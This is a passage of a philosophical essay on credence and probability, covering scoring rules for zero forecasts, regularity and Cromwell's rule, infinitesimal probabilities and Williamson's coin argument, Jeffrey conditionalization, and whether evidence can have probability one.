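Most forecasters never have to bet on their forecasts, but other people can still measure how far those forecasts were from the truth. Jennifer Carr's *Epistemic Utility Theory and the Aim of Belief* describes how philosophers combine such measures with decision theory to argue for rules about credence. Two common measures score a forecast of zero very differently.

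Suppose a forecaster reports a probability q for an event. The Brier score is the squared distance between the report and the outcome, so it is (1 − q)² if the event happens and q² if it doesn't. The logarithmic score is the negative logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, so it is −ln q if the event happens and −ln(1 − q) if it doesn't. Lower is better for both scores. If the forecaster reports zero and the event happens, the Brier score is 1, the worst possible, and the logarithmic score is infinite.

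Both scores reward honesty. If the forecaster's real credence is p, the expected Brier score of reporting q is:

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

Only the last term depends on the report, and it is smallest when q equals p. A forecaster who reports anything other than their credence therefore expects an extra penalty of (q − p)². With a credence of 10^−6 and a report of zero, this is 10^−12. A forecaster with a credence of 0.50 who reports 0.51 expects an extra penalty of 0.0001, a hundred million times larger.

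For the logarithmic score, the extra expected penalty is:

p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

This is also zero when q equals p, but it goes to infinity as q approaches zero. The table gives both extra penalties for a forecaster whose credence is one in a million.

| Report | Extra expected Brier penalty | Extra expected logarithmic penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 10^−3 | 1.0 × 10^−6 | 9.9 × 10^−4 |
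| 10^−6 (honest) | 0 | 0 |
| 10^−9 | 1.0 × 10^−12 | 5.9 × 10^−6 |
| 10^−100 | 1.0 × 10^−12 | 2.2 × 10^−4 |
| 0 | 1.0 × 10^−12 | infinite |

Even if the event happens, the Brier score hardly distinguishes the two forecasters. The one who reported zero gets a penalty of 1, and the one who honestly reported one in a million gets 0.999998. Under the logarithmic score, the honest forecaster gets a penalty of about 13.8, while the other gets an infinite penalty that no later forecasts can offset.

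The difference grows with the number of forecasts. Suppose a forecaster reports zero for each of a million independent events that each have a probability of one in a million. Compared with reporting the true probabilities, this adds one millionth to the forecaster's total expected Brier penalty. But there is a 63% probability that at least one of the events happens, which would make the total logarithmic score infinite.

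The logarithmic score behaves this way because of its connection to Bayes' theorem. A forecaster's total score is the negative logarithm of the probability they gave to the whole sequence of outcomes, so the difference between two forecasters' totals is the logarithm of a likelihood ratio. Someone using the outcomes as evidence to compare the two forecasters' models would update by exactly that ratio. A model that gave zero probability to something that happened has a likelihood of zero, and no later prediction can raise it. The Brier score has no such connection, and under it a forecaster can make up for one bad miss with many good forecasts.

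Under both scores, a forecaster with a positive credence should not report zero, but the scores differ in how much the mistake matters. Under the Brier score, rounding one in a million down to zero is a smaller error than almost any other a forecaster makes, and convenience is a good excuse for it, but under the logarithmic score it is the worst error they can make. Even under the logarithmic score, though, the expected penalty for reporting a tiny number above zero is small. A forecaster with a credence of one in a million expects to lose less by reporting 10^−100 than by reporting one in a thousand, so the score gives little support to a practical minimum.

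Neither score measures how useful the forecast is for a given decision. A reader who relies on the reported zero would turn down a £1 precaution against a one-in-a-million loss of £10 million, giving up an expected gain of £9. If the possible loss were smaller, rounding might cost them nothing.

Neither score shows that it is wrong to have credence zero. A forecaster with credence zero expects no penalty from reporting it, even under the logarithmic score, because by the usual convention an infinite penalty with probability zero adds nothing to the expected penalty. The weak-dominance argument from betting doesn't carry over to the scores. If the event doesn't happen, a report of zero scores better than any other report, so no other report weakly dominates it.

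A defender of regularity could add the principle that nobody should risk an infinite penalty. With finitely many outcomes, this principle would require regularity, but the defender would need to justify preferring the logarithmic score. With the dart, as with Lindley's exact widths, nobody could follow the principle using ordinary numbers. The scoring argument is therefore best read as a rule for forecasters, and its force depends on the score. It gives ideal reasoners a reason only to report the credences they have.

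### What a credence of zero means

Easwaran suspects that most defenders of regularity are motivated by a simpler argument, which they seldom state. Someone who has not ruled out a claim finds it more likely than a contradiction, and a rational person has a higher credence in whichever claim they find more likely. A contradiction has credence zero, so any claim that a rational person has not ruled out has a credence above zero. On this view, a sitter who gives credence zero to the chair's collapse misreports their state of mind, because they give the same credence to the claim that the chair will both collapse and not collapse.

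Easwaran denies that greater confidence always requires a higher numerical credence. In his view, a description of what someone believes includes their credences, the possibilities they leave open, and their conditional credences. Either of the last two can distinguish a possible claim from a contradiction when both have credence zero.

He offers two ways to do this. One is to say that a person is more confident in p than in q if P(p) is greater than P(q), or if every possibility in which q is true is also one in which p is true, but not the other way around. A contradiction is true in no possibility, so the claim that the dart lands exactly on ½ ranks above it. The other is to suppose that either p or q is true and ask which is more probable:

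P(p | p or q) > P(q | p or q)

If p is the dart landing on ½ and q is a contradiction, then "p or q" is equivalent to p. Conditional on p, p has probability one and q has probability zero, so p ranks higher. This conditions on something of probability zero, which the ratio formula doesn't allow but Popper's theory does. De Finetti had proposed the first ordering earlier, along with a third that resembles the second but compares only the parts of the two claims that don't overlap.

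Thong found a case that all three orderings get wrong. Imagine a fair lottery that picks a point between 0 and 1. A person should be equally confident that the point lies in any two intervals of the same length, so they should be as confident in the interval from 0.1 to 0.2 as in the interval from 0.8 to 0.9, with both ends included in each. Now remove the point 0.2 from the first interval. The lottery might have picked that point, and every possible event is supposed to rank above an impossible one, so the person should be slightly less confident in what is left than in the full interval. They should therefore also be less confident in it than in the interval from 0.8 to 0.9.

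None of the orderings gives this result. Both claims have credence 0.1, because a single point has probability zero. Neither interval contains the other. Given that the point lies in one of them, each has probability 0.5. The intervals don't overlap, so de Finetti's third ordering compares the same two probabilities.

Thong concludes that Easwaran's attack on the argument fails as it stands, but does not consider the case decisive against Easwaran's general position. Someone may find a better ordering, or Easwaran could keep his conditions as sufficient for greater confidence without claiming that they are necessary. The dart landing on ½ would then still rank above a contradiction, but the theory would not rank the two intervals against each other. Other philosophers, including Williamson and Alexander Pruss, reject the starting point that a rational person must be more confident in every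 possible event than in an impossible one.

Thong's case also counts against the argument that Easwaran was attacking. If the person really is more confident in one interval than in the other, although both have credence 0.1, then greater confidence doesn't always go with a higher real number. To keep the premise that it does, a defender of regularity has to add infinitesimals to the real numbers. So the case refutes Easwaran's proposed replacements for the premise, but it doesn't defend the premise for real-valued credences.

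All of this depends on there being infinitely many possibilities. With a chair, small positive probabilities are available, so a sitter who finds collapse more likely than a contradiction can assign one to collapse. Easwaran's reply shows that they could assign zero and still treat collapse as possible, but it gives no reason to do so. For ideal reasoners, then, the argument creates a presumption against zero in finite cases but doesn't settle the infinite ones.

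Forecasters have a more practical reason to distinguish a negligible probability from zero, because readers see only the published number, not the possibilities the forecaster left open or the forecaster's conditional credences. If a forecaster thinks a collapse is possible but negligibly likely and publishes "0%", readers cannot tell whether the forecaster has ruled it out. Publishing "less than one in a million" would avoid the problem.

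## Possible events with probability zero

A forecaster who thinks a chair might collapse can always find a positive number small enough to describe the risk. When there are infinitely many possible outcomes, there may be no such number. Philosophers usually illustrate this with two examples. In one, the center of a dart, sharp or blunt, could land at any point on a line from 0 to 1. In the other, someone tosses a fair coin forever, and each possible outcome is an endless sequence of heads and tails.

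The probability that the first n tosses of a fair coin all land heads is 1/2^n. An endless run of heads has to start with n heads, so its probability is at most 1/2^n, whatever n is. This limit is about 0.001 for ten tosses and halves with each further toss, so it eventually falls below any positive real number. If the probability of an endless run of heads is a real number, it must therefore be zero. The same argument gives every other endless sequence probability zero, even though tossing the coin endlessly must produce one of them.

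### Why nearly every outcome gets zero

A short proof shows that biasing the coin, or letting the dart favor some points over others, can't eliminate the zero probabilities.

In any set of mutually exclusive outcomes, at most n can have a probability of 1/n or more, because n + 1 such outcomes would have a total probability above one. For example, at most 1,000 outcomes can have a probability of one in a thousand or more. Every positive real number is at least 1/n for some n, so we can list all the outcomes with positive probability by starting with any that have probability 1, then adding any others with at least 1/2, then any others with at least 1/3, and so on. Each step adds finitely many outcomes, so every outcome with positive probability has a numbered place on the list. The set of these outcomes is therefore countable, which means that all its members fit on such a list.

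No list, even an infinite one, can contain every endless sequence of heads and tails, as Georg Cantor showed in the nineteenth century. For any list, we can construct a sequence whose first toss differs from the first toss of the first sequence, whose second toss differs from the second toss of the second sequence, and so on. This sequence is not on the list. A similar argument covers the points on a line. However a person distributes their credence, only countably many points or sequences can have positive probability, so uncountably many get zero.

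Countable infinities are less of a problem. Someone with possibilities numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on can give them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, which add up to one. But under the standard rules, they can't give every possibility the same probability. Imagine a fair lottery with one ticket for every positive whole number. If each ticket had a probability of one in a million, the probabilities of 1,000,001 tickets would add up to more than one, and any other positive real number fails the same way. If each ticket has probability zero, the standard rule for infinite sums, called countable additivity, makes the total zero instead of one. De Finetti kept the fair lottery by requiring additivity only for finitely many claims at a time, but each ticket still had probability zero.

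Results like these are the core of Hájek's case against regularity. In *What Conditional Probability Could Not Be*, he proves that every probability assignment over uncountably many possibilities has uncountably many "trouble spots". These are genuine possibilities with probability zero, an infinitesimal probability, a vague probability or no probability at all. Some possibilities have no probability because the axiom of choice, a mathematical principle, implies that some sets of points are too irregular to have a length. Standard probability theory leaves these "nonmeasurable" sets out.

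Pruss shows in *Regular probability comparisons imply the Banach–Tarski paradox* that anything like regular probabilities already implies a weak version of the axiom of choice. This version is enough to prove the Banach–Tarski paradox, that a ball can be divided into a few pieces and reassembled into two balls of the original size. Rejecting the axiom of choice would therefore not help a defender of regularity avoid the irregular sets that come with it.

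### Infinitesimal probabilities

The proof above assumes that probabilities are real numbers. In 1980 Skyrms and Lewis each suggested dropping that assumption. Abraham Robinson had shown in the 1960s that the real numbers can be extended to a larger system, the hyperreals, which also contains infinitesimals. These are positive numbers smaller than every positive real number. The ordinary rules of algebra still hold, so if ε is infinitesimal, 2ε is twice as large and 1/ε is larger than every whole number. Any finite multiple of ε is still infinitesimal, so finitely many outcomes with probability ε cannot add up to more than one. The proof fails because it assumes that every positive number is at least 1/n for some whole number n, which is false of ε.

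Bernstein and Wattenberg showed in 1969 that every point on the line from 0 to 1 can have the same infinitesimal probability, while the probability of any ordinary region stays infinitely close to its length. The most developed theory for philosophical purposes is in *Infinitesimal Probabilities* (Benci, Horsten and Wenmackers, 2016). It is designed to give every set of outcomes a probability and every possible event a positive one, to let probabilities add up even over infinite collections, and to allow fair lotteries of any size.

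In *Popper Functions, Lexicographical Probability, and Non-Archimedean Probability*, Brickhill and Horsten (2018) describe the construction as taking finite "snapshots" of the possibilities. For the lottery, the nth snapshot contains tickets 1 to n, and the table gives the share of each snapshot that some events take up.

| Tickets in the snapshot | Ticket 7 | Ticket 7 or 8 | An even-numbered ticket |
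|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 3/6 |
| 7 | 1/7 | 1/7 | 3/7 |
| 8 | 1/8 | 2/8 | 4/8 |
| 9 | 1/9 | 2/9 | 4/9 |
| 10 | 1/10 | 2/10 | 5/10 |

The ordinary limit of ticket 7's share is zero. The theory instead treats the whole sequence of shares as a single new number, and sequences that differ in only finitely many snapshots count as the same number. Ticket 7's share is positive from the seventh snapshot on, but it eventually falls below any given positive real number, so the new number is a positive infinitesimal. If α is the infinite number represented by the sequence of snapshot sizes 1, 2, 3 and so on, every ticket has probability 1/α. The probability that ticket 7 or 8 wins is 2/α.

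The even-numbered tickets are harder, because their share is exactly one half when the snapshot size is even and slightly less when it is odd. The theory needs a rule, called an ultrafilter, to determine which snapshots count. The probability of an even number is 1/2 if the even sizes count and 1/2 − 1/(2α) if the odd sizes count. *Non-Archimedean Probability* (Benci, Horsten and Wenmackers, 2018) shows that using only snapshots whose size is a factorial (1, 2, 6, 24, 120 and so on) gives the multiples of any number k a probability of exactly 1/k.

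The ratio formula for conditional probability is undefined when the condition has probability zero, but it works when the condition has an infinitesimal probability instead. If each ticket has the infinitesimal probability 1/α, then given that the winning ticket is 1, 2 or 3, the probability that it is ticket 1 is 1/α divided by 3/α, or 1/3. Popper's primitive conditional probabilities also give 1/3, and Brickhill and Horsten prove that the two approaches always agree up to an infinitesimal difference.

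For the coin, each snapshot consists of a few endless sequences with every possible string of n tosses placed in front of each. Exactly half the sequences in each snapshot start with heads, and a quarter start with two heads. Every finite run therefore keeps its usual probability, and all the endless sequences have the same infinitesimal probability.

Hájek objected that for any particular system of hyperreals, some set of possibilities is too large for the system to give each one a positive probability, just as the real numbers cannot give every point on a line a positive probability. Hofweber (2014), in *Cardinality Arguments*, and Benci and colleagues reply that this assumes we must choose the numbers before we know the possibilities. If we choose them afterward, we can always find a large enough system. This answers the objection, but no single scale of probability then covers every case.

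### Williamson's endless run of heads

In 2007 Williamson argued in *How Probable Is an Infinite Sequence of Heads?* that infinitesimals can't preserve regularity even for the coin. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin once a second forever. Let H1 be the event that every toss lands heads, and H2 the event that every toss from the second onward does.

1. H1 happens exactly when the first toss lands heads and H2 happens.
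2. The coin is fair and the tosses are independent, so P(H1) = ½ × P(H2).
3. H2 is an endless run of heads just like H1, except that it starts a second later, so P(H2) = P(H1).
4. So P(H1) = ½ × P(H1).
5. Only zero equals half of itself, so P(H1) = 0.

The last step also holds for infinitesimals, because half of ε is smaller than ε. To support the third step, Williamson imagined a second coin exactly like the first, with its tosses starting at the same time as the first coin's second toss. An endless run of heads on the second coin should be as probable as H1, since the starting time makes no difference. It should also be as probable as H2, since the tosses in the two runs happen at the same times. So H1 and H2 should be equally probable.

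Defenders of infinitesimals have to reject the third step. In the theory of Benci and colleagues, H1 contains one endless sequence, all heads, and H2 contains that sequence and one more, a tail followed by all heads. H2 is therefore exactly twice as probable as H1, which agrees with the second step and contradicts the third.

Howson (2016), in *Regularity and infinitely tossed coins*, considers the third step a plain mistake. Williamson called H1 and H2 isomorphic (having the same structure), but a set with one member can't have the same structure as a set with two. Howson adds that Bernstein and Wattenberg had already given every point on a line an equal infinitesimal probability. These points correspond to endless sequences of zeros and ones, so it would be very strange if such an assignment became impossible just because the ones were read as heads.

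Parker (2018), in *Symmetry arguments against regular probability*, replies that Williamson was comparing physical events, not the sets that represent them in a model. Each toss in the first run corresponds to the next toss in the second, and the physical situation is the same. The extra sequence in H2 appears only because the model records the first toss, which has nothing to do with H2. If such irrelevant details counted, winning the lottery would be a double event, because a winner may or may not have tuna for lunch.

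Benci and colleagues have a different objection, that Williamson confused a comparison between two models with a comparison within one. If one model starts counting at the first toss and another at the second, H1 in the first model has the same probability as H2 in the second. This doesn't show that H1 and H2 have the same probability within one model. Parker answers that Williamson gave a reason for equating them in any accurate model, which is that they are physically alike. No regular model can equate them, since it must give all heads from a later toss a higher probability than all heads from an earlier one.

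Parker also gives an argument for the third step, with two premises:

- The laws of physics are the same at all places and times.
- The laws and the local circumstances determine the chance of an event.

If both premises are true, two events that differ only in when they happen have the same chance, and by the Principal Principle a person who knows this should have the same credence in each. Parker's replies seem right to me about what Williamson meant, since Williamson's stated reason was physical similarity. But one can accept those replies and still reject the premises. Hofweber, for example, denies that laws and local circumstances determine chances, because he considers it a conceptual truth that an event with zero chance doesn't happen.

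A related argument needs only a single throw of a dart, so it may persuade somebody who accepts odd results about endless tossing but not about a dart. Parker used versions of it in *More Trouble for Regular Probabilities* (2012). A dart hits a round board, and we record its direction from the center as a point on the rim. We mark the rightmost point of the rim, then the point one radian (about 57 degrees) counterclockwise from it, then the point one radian further, and so on forever. A full turn is 2π radians, an irrational number, so the marks never coincide. If we rotate all the marks counterclockwise by one radian, each moves to the next one's place, leaving the original set without its first point.

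If the throw favors no direction, the original set and the rotated set are equally probable. But the original set is the rotated one plus the first point, so that point must have probability zero, even if infinitesimal probabilities are allowed. Pruss (2020) worked out the general conditions in *Non-Classical Probabilities Invariant Under Symmetries*. In particular, regular probabilities can't be invariant under a group containing a movement that turns some set into a proper part of itself, as this rotation does.

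The argument assumes that a perfectly symmetric throw is possible, though Parker admits that nobody has described an uncontroversial physical example of one. A defender of regularity can say that real chances always depart from perfect symmetry by infinitesimal amounts, and no record of throws could show otherwise. But they must then hold that a perfectly symmetric throw is impossible, which is a strong conclusion to draw from a principle about open-mindedness.

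### How far to trust symmetry

Goodsell and Nebel argue in *Symmetry, Invariance, and Imprecise Probability* (forthcoming in *Mind*) that the symmetry premise is false in its general form, whether or not one accepts regularity. They imagine a particle that flies from the center of a hollow sphere and hits one point on its surface. The symmetry premise implies that any two sets of points that differ by a rotation are equally likely to contain the point the particle hits.

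The mathematician Raphael Robinson proved in 1947 that the surface of a sphere can be divided into four sets, A, B, C and D, with a surprising property. One rotation turns B into B, C and D together, and another turns C into A, B and C together. The contradiction follows in a few steps:

1. By symmetry, the particle is as likely to land in B as in B, C or D.
2. Adding A to both sides makes it as likely to land in A or B as anywhere on the sphere.
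3. So it is no more likely to land in C or D than to do something impossible.
4. By symmetry again, it is as likely to land in C as in A, B or C.
5. Adding D to both sides makes it as likely to land in C or D as anywhere on the sphere.
6. So landing somewhere on the sphere is no more likely than something impossible.

The last line is absurd. The proof uses only symmetry and additivity, so one of them must be false, and Goodsell and Nebel reject symmetry. They support this choice with another result from Pruss. If prizes can get better and worse without end, one can assign a prize to every point so that a certain rotation improves the prize at every point except two. Symmetry implies that the rotated arrangement is no better than the original, although it gives a better prize unless the particle lands on one of those two points.

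This weakens Williamson's argument less than it may seem to, because Robinson's four sets are nonmeasurable and Williamson's argument uses only simple sets, as Goodsell and Nebel acknowledge. Someone can restrict symmetry to measurable sets and still make the argument. Goodsell and Nebel answer that a restricted symmetry principle loses much of its appeal, so a defender of regularity has less reason to accept it. That is a fair point, but the restricted principle is consistent with additivity, and the ordinary theory of probability satisfies both. Neither side has shown that the other's position is contradictory, so the choice between restricted symmetry and regularity remains open.

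### More distinctions than anyone makes

Even if infinitesimal probabilities are consistent, they may not describe anybody's beliefs. Easwaran complains that hyperreals "make too many distinctions". For example, a person who considers the lottery fair presumably has a credence of about one half that an even number will win. Nothing in their state of mind determines whether this credence is exactly 1/2 or 1/2 − 1/(2α), but a hyperreal model must assign an exact value. *Underdetermination of infinitesimal probabilities* (Pruss 2018) reports that Hájek had tentatively raised a similar worry, that one cannot specify a particular system of hyperreals, so any choice is arbitrary.

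Benci and colleagues accept that their models aren't unique and deny that every infinite situation has one best model. Bottazzi and Katz (2025), in *History of Archimedean and Non-Archimedean Approaches to Uniform Processes*, argue that critics of these models have the same problem. They consider a fair spinner, an ideal pointer equally likely to stop anywhere on a circle. People may want its probabilities to stay the same under all rotations, to cover every set of points, or to be positive for every possible outcome. Bottazzi and Katz show that, in standard set theory, no combination of the usual requirements picks out a single model, whether it uses real numbers or infinitesimals.

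The comparison only partly succeeds. With real numbers, rotational symmetry fixes the probability of ordinary regions such as arcs of the circle, since each arc's probability is its share of the circle. Rotationally symmetric real-valued models differ only over irregular sets that nobody bets on or measures. A hyperreal model requires a choice about something as simple as the probability that the winning ticket has an even number. Easwaran's complaint therefore still applies to infinitesimals as a description of a person's credences, but not to their use in calculation.

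Bottazzi and Katz also criticize Williamson and Parker for treating an endless sequence of tosses as a physical event. They regard it as only one possible mathematical model of a vast number of tosses. In another, the number of tosses is N, an infinite hyperreal whole number. All heads then has probability 1/2^N, and all heads after the first toss has probability 1/2^(N−1), which is twice as large. This is to be expected, because the second run is one toss shorter, as it would be with a finite number of tosses.

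This avoids Williamson's argument by changing the example. If real situations involve only a vast but finite number of tosses, then every outcome has a positive real-valued probability and infinitesimals are unnecessary. If endless tossing is possible, as Benci and colleagues want their theory to allow, then Williamson's question about it still needs an answer.

### Whether any of this affects ordinary claims

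Lindley's version of the rule already allows for the dart, because for continuous quantities it requires a positive probability only for ranges of values, and a measurement can only narrow a value to a range. If the dart is equally likely to land anywhere on the line, someone who measures its position to the nearest thousandth will report one of about a thousand results, each with a probability of about 0.001. Likewise, people can observe only finitely many coin tosses. A chair's collapse is also like a range rather than a single point, because countless slightly different movements of its joints would all count as collapsing.

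Assigning probability zero to an endless run of heads also depends on being sure that the coin is fair. Someone with credence one in a million that it has two heads should have at least that credence in an endless run of heads. Williamson stipulated a fair coin because he was discussing its chances, but a person who follows Cromwell's rule would not be certain that a real coin is fair. The proof about uncountable outcomes applies to this person too, so they must still give most other sequences probability zero.

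The problem is more serious for whole histories of the world. Bottazzi and Katz quote the philosopher Adam Elga's observation that many systems of chancy laws, including some that physicists have taken seriously, give zero chance to every individual history. Benci and colleagues worry that a person could then never update on what actually happened. But scientists never observe a complete history. They compare theories by the probabilities, or probability densities, that the theories give to measurements of limited precision, and these can be positive for every theory being compared.

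In *A Classical Way Forward for the Regularity and Normalization Problems*, Pruss (2021) agrees that endless coin tosses and continuous spinners don't come up in scientific practice, but holds that other cases of the problem do. He thinks real numbers can handle those cases if we choose probabilities that preserve "enough" regularity.

A zero could do harm when a hypothesis gives an exact value for a constant of nature. Physicists take seriously the hypothesis that the photon's mass is exactly zero. Someone who spreads their credence smoothly over all the possible masses gives this hypothesis probability zero, even though their density is positive everywhere, as Lindley required. No measurement of finite precision can then raise that probability, for the same reason that moon rocks can't persuade the green cheese skeptic. Lindley might answer that a mass extremely close to zero is good enough,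 as he did about the straight line and the curve. A physicist who wants to test the exact claim can instead give it a credence of, say, 0.1 and spread the other 0.9 over the remaining masses.

The expressions of any given language can be listed, shortest first and then alphabetically, so the values they describe are countable. A person could therefore, in principle, give a positive credence to every value of a constant that the language can specify. The values left with probability zero would be those that no expression in the language describes, and no measurement of finite precision could distinguish any of them from its neighbors.

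## Whether evidence and knowledge can have probability one

Suppose someone sees that a thermometer reads 20 degrees. If they conditionalize on E, the claim that the thermometer read 20, their credence in E becomes one, as with the misreported experiment. But E is contingent. The thermometer could have read 19, and they could have misread it. Lindley allowed probability one only for truths of logic, so anyone who conditionalizes on an observation like this violates his rule.

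### Evidence that cannot be taken back

Suppose a companion with better eyesight now says that the thermometer read 26. If the first person gave this remark some positive probability beforehand, conditionalizing on it can't lower their credence of one in their own reading, so they must be sure that the companion is wrong. If the companion produces a photograph in which the thermometer reads 26, the first person must conclude that the photograph is misleading.

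Someone less committed would do better. Suppose the glance left them with credence 0.95 that the reading was 20 and 0.05 that it was 26. If the companion is 200 times more likely to say "26" when the reading is 26 than when it is 20, hearing "26" changes the odds in favor of 20 from 19 to 1 to 19 to 200, a credence of about 0.09.

One repair is to update on a more modest claim, such as that the thermometer looked to the person as if it read 20. The American philosopher C. I. Lewis (not David Lewis, who appeared earlier) thought that all empirical knowledge needed a foundation of this kind. In *An Analysis of Knowledge and Valuation* (1946) he wrote, "If anything is to be probable then something must be certain", and he took present experience to be the certain part. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Clarence Irving Lewis* gives the example of a person who seems to see a table and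 therefore expects, with some likelihood, to feel something hard if they reach out. The expectation can be wrong, but on C. I. Lewis's view the person can't be wrong about how things look to them now.

People often support his claim with an argument about chains of evidence. Suppose A is 90% probable given B, B is 90% probable given C, and so on. Multiplying gives 0.35 after ten steps and 0.005 after fifty, so it seems that no probability will be left unless the chain ends in a certainty. But this leaves out the possibility that A is true although B is false. The full formula is:

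P(A) = P(A|B) × P(B) + P(A|not-B) × P(not-B)

Suppose each claim in a chain is 90% probable if the next one is true and 30% probable if it is false. As the chain gets longer, the credence in the first claim approaches 0.75. With ten steps, it is between 0.74 and 0.76 whatever credence the last claim has, from zero to one. So the arithmetic doesn't require certainty anywhere. C. I. Lewis could still ask what justifies the 90% and the 30%, which the calculation doesn't show.

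### Jeffrey's rule

Jeffrey, whose way of updating avoids new certainties, thought that no fact about the world need be certain. He called this position radical probabilism and liked to say that it was "probabilities all the way down". According to the abstract of *Radical probabilism and Bayesian conditioning*, the position holds that a change of belief can be justified without learning anything for certain.

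Jeffrey wrote in *Bayesianism with a Human Face* that "the senses are not telegraph lines", meaning that experience doesn't arrive as sentences to update on. One of his examples, taken from the statisticians Persi Diaconis and Sandy Zabell, is a recording of someone reading Shakespeare. You know the reader is either Laurence Olivier or John Gielgud, and you think them about equally likely. After a few words you are about 90% sure it is Gielgud. Definite features of the sound made you think so, but you couldn't describe them, and you wouldn't recognize the right description if someone else wrote it. So you have no sentence E to conditionalize on, although you had good reason to change your mind. Jeffrey thought that people recognize friends' faces, handwriting and familiar foods in the same way.

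His rule takes the new credences in a few claims as given and works out the rest. Let E₁, E₂ and so on be claims of which exactly one is true. If P is the person's credence function before the experience and Q the one after it, then for any claim H:

Q(H) = P(H|E₁) × Q(E₁) + P(H|E₂) × Q(E₂) + …

The new credence in H is an average of the old conditional credences, weighted by the new credences in the E's. If one of the E's gets credence one, the rule becomes ordinary conditionalization.

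Jeffrey's best-known example is a piece of cloth seen by candlelight. Suppose someone finds a cloth in the hall at night and wonders whether it belongs to a neighbor, who mostly buys green cloth.

| Color | Credence before looking | Credence after looking | Credence that it is the neighbor's, given the color |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| Blue | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Violet | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.10 |

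Before looking, the person's credence that the cloth is the neighbor's is 0.42. Afterward it is 0.80 × 0.70 + 0.20 × 0.25 + 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.615. In daylight the cloth looks plainly blue, and the person's credences in green, blue and violet become 0.02, 0.97 and 0.01. The same formula now gives 0.211. Someone who had conditionalized on "the cloth is green" the night before would have moved to 0.80 and would still be there after seeing a blue cloth in the morning.

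Jeffrey's rule holds only under a condition called rigidity, which Diaconis and Zabell (1982) define in *Updating Subjective Probability* as credences conditional on each E staying the same. Suppose the candle also shows that the cloth is silk, and the neighbor never buys silk. Then the credence that the cloth is the neighbor's, given that it is green, should drop far below 0.80, and the formula with the old figures gives the wrong answer.

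Ordinary conditionalization needs rigidity too. Jeffrey's chapter *Probability* gives the example of a bag of jelly beans in which you know that half the green ones are lime and half are mint. You pull one out and see that it is green, so conditionalizing on "green" gives mint a probability of 1/2. But if you also know that mint is twice as common as lime among beans of that exact shade, your credence in mint should be 2/3. You are certain that the bean is green, but you have also learned its shade, which may be hard to put into words.

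With finitely many possibilities, people can always make the formula fit by taking each complete possibility as one of the E's. Jeffrey pointed out that this amounts to starting over, because the person then has to supply every new credence directly. The rule is useful only when the experience bears directly on a few claims and affects everything else through them.

Bogen (2017), in *Notes to Theory and Observation in Science*, credits Jeffrey with showing how to do what C. I. Lewis thought impossible. That is right about updating, but it is less clear that Jeffrey answered the question about justification, because his rule doesn't assess the new credences that go into it. A person who raised their credence in green to 0.99 in bad light would follow the formula as faithfully as the person who raised it to only 0.70. Jeffrey accepted that people often can't say what justified such a number,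 but he didn't think this made them irrational.

It helps to separate the effect of the look from the person's earlier opinion. In the example, the odds of green against blue went from 1 to 1 to 2.8 to 1, so the look multiplied the odds of green by 2.8. Someone who got the same look but first thought blue four times as likely as green should still think blue more likely afterward. Two people can compare and argue about the factor, and they can test it by checking how often a cloth that looks like that by candlelight turns out to be green.

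### Giving contingent claims probability one

Besides having degrees of confidence, most people take some things as settled. Jeffrey called this yes-or-no mode of judgment "dogmatism" in his last book, *Subjective Probability*, and admitted that he knew of no satisfactory detailed account of how it relates to probabilistic judgment. His earlier essay *Probable knowledge* had proposed giving the concept of belief the role that philosophers usually give to knowledge. Several philosophers instead think that a person who has properly settled a question can give the answer probability one, and that the mistake is to suppose that the question can't then be reopened.

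Isaac Levi developed this view in *The Enterprise of Knowledge* (1980). He called everything a person takes for granted at a given time their corpus of knowledge. A claim is a serious possibility for them if it is consistent with that corpus. A person divides their credence only among serious possibilities, so everything in the corpus has probability one. Levi held that people are infallible from their own point of view, since they see no serious possibility that anything in their corpus is false. He also held that they are corrigible, since they can have good reason to remove something from it.

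Levi called the removal of a claim from the corpus "contraction". It is a separate step from conditionalization and has its own justification. Suppose the person with the thermometer has E in their corpus, along with a policy of believing the companion's reports. When the companion says "26", the policy adds a claim that contradicts E. The person now has to give something up, and Levi advised choosing the contraction that loses the least informational value. He also thought a person could contract when there was no contradiction to resolve, to give a fair hearing to a theory that their corpus rules out.

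Williamson arrived at a similar structure in a different way in *Knowledge and Its Limits* (2000). He held that a person's evidence is exactly what they know, and that the evidential probability of a claim is its probability given all of that evidence. Anything a person knows therefore has evidential probability one, including contingent facts about thermometers. Knowing requires truth, so if the thermometer read 26, the person who misread it never had E as evidence, however clear it seemed. One difficulty for this view is that people can be wrong about what their own evidence is. Another is whether anyone can know a claim about the future that has a tiny quantum chance of being false.

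Levi and Williamson can both let a probability fall from one, because neither calculates today's probabilities from yesterday's. Both work from a standing function, P₀, and whatever the person takes for granted or knows now, K:

P(A) = P₀(A|K)

While E is part of K, its probability is one. If the person loses E, they recalculate with the smaller K, and E gets whatever probability the standing function P₀ gives it in light of the rest. For Levi, this function is a person's commitment about which credences go with which corpus, while for Williamson it measures how plausible claims are before any investigation. Suppose someone watches a red ball and a black ball go into an empty bag, then draws 10,000 times with replacement and gets red each time. If the bag holds one of each, the probability of this is about 10^−3010. On Williamson's account, the draws can make the person lose the knowledge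 that a black ball went in. The probability that one went in then drops below one, although conditionalizing on each draw in turn would have kept it at one.

This recalculation works only if P₀ assigns a positive probability to the thermometer not having read 20. So the views that seem to reject Cromwell's rule still need something like it for the standing function, much as David Lewis applied regularity only to initial credences. The formula doesn't determine when E should leave K. Levi offered reasons for contraction, but applying them takes judgment, and Williamson would say only that the person no longer knows E.

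Other philosophers make probability one depend on context. In *Belief Is Credence One (In Context)* (2013), Roger Clarke argued that outright belief is credence one and that credences depend partly on which alternatives a person takes seriously at the time. Clarke and Staffel debate whether the two states differ in *Are Credences Different from Beliefs?* (2022). Clarke treats belief as a special case of credence, as a circle is a special case of an ellipse.

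Part of the appeal of requiring credence one for belief is that the main rival view has trouble with lotteries. The rival, which Titelbaum calls the Lockean thesis in *Precise Credences*, holds that believing something is having a credence in it above some threshold short of one. Suppose the threshold is 0.99 and a fair lottery has 1,000 tickets, one of which must win. The credence that any given ticket will lose is 0.999, so a person believes of each ticket that it will lose, and also believes that one will win. These beliefs can't all be true. Raising the threshold doesn't help, because a bigger lottery creates the same problem. If belief requires credence one, the person doesn't believe that any particular ticket will lose, and their beliefs are consistent.

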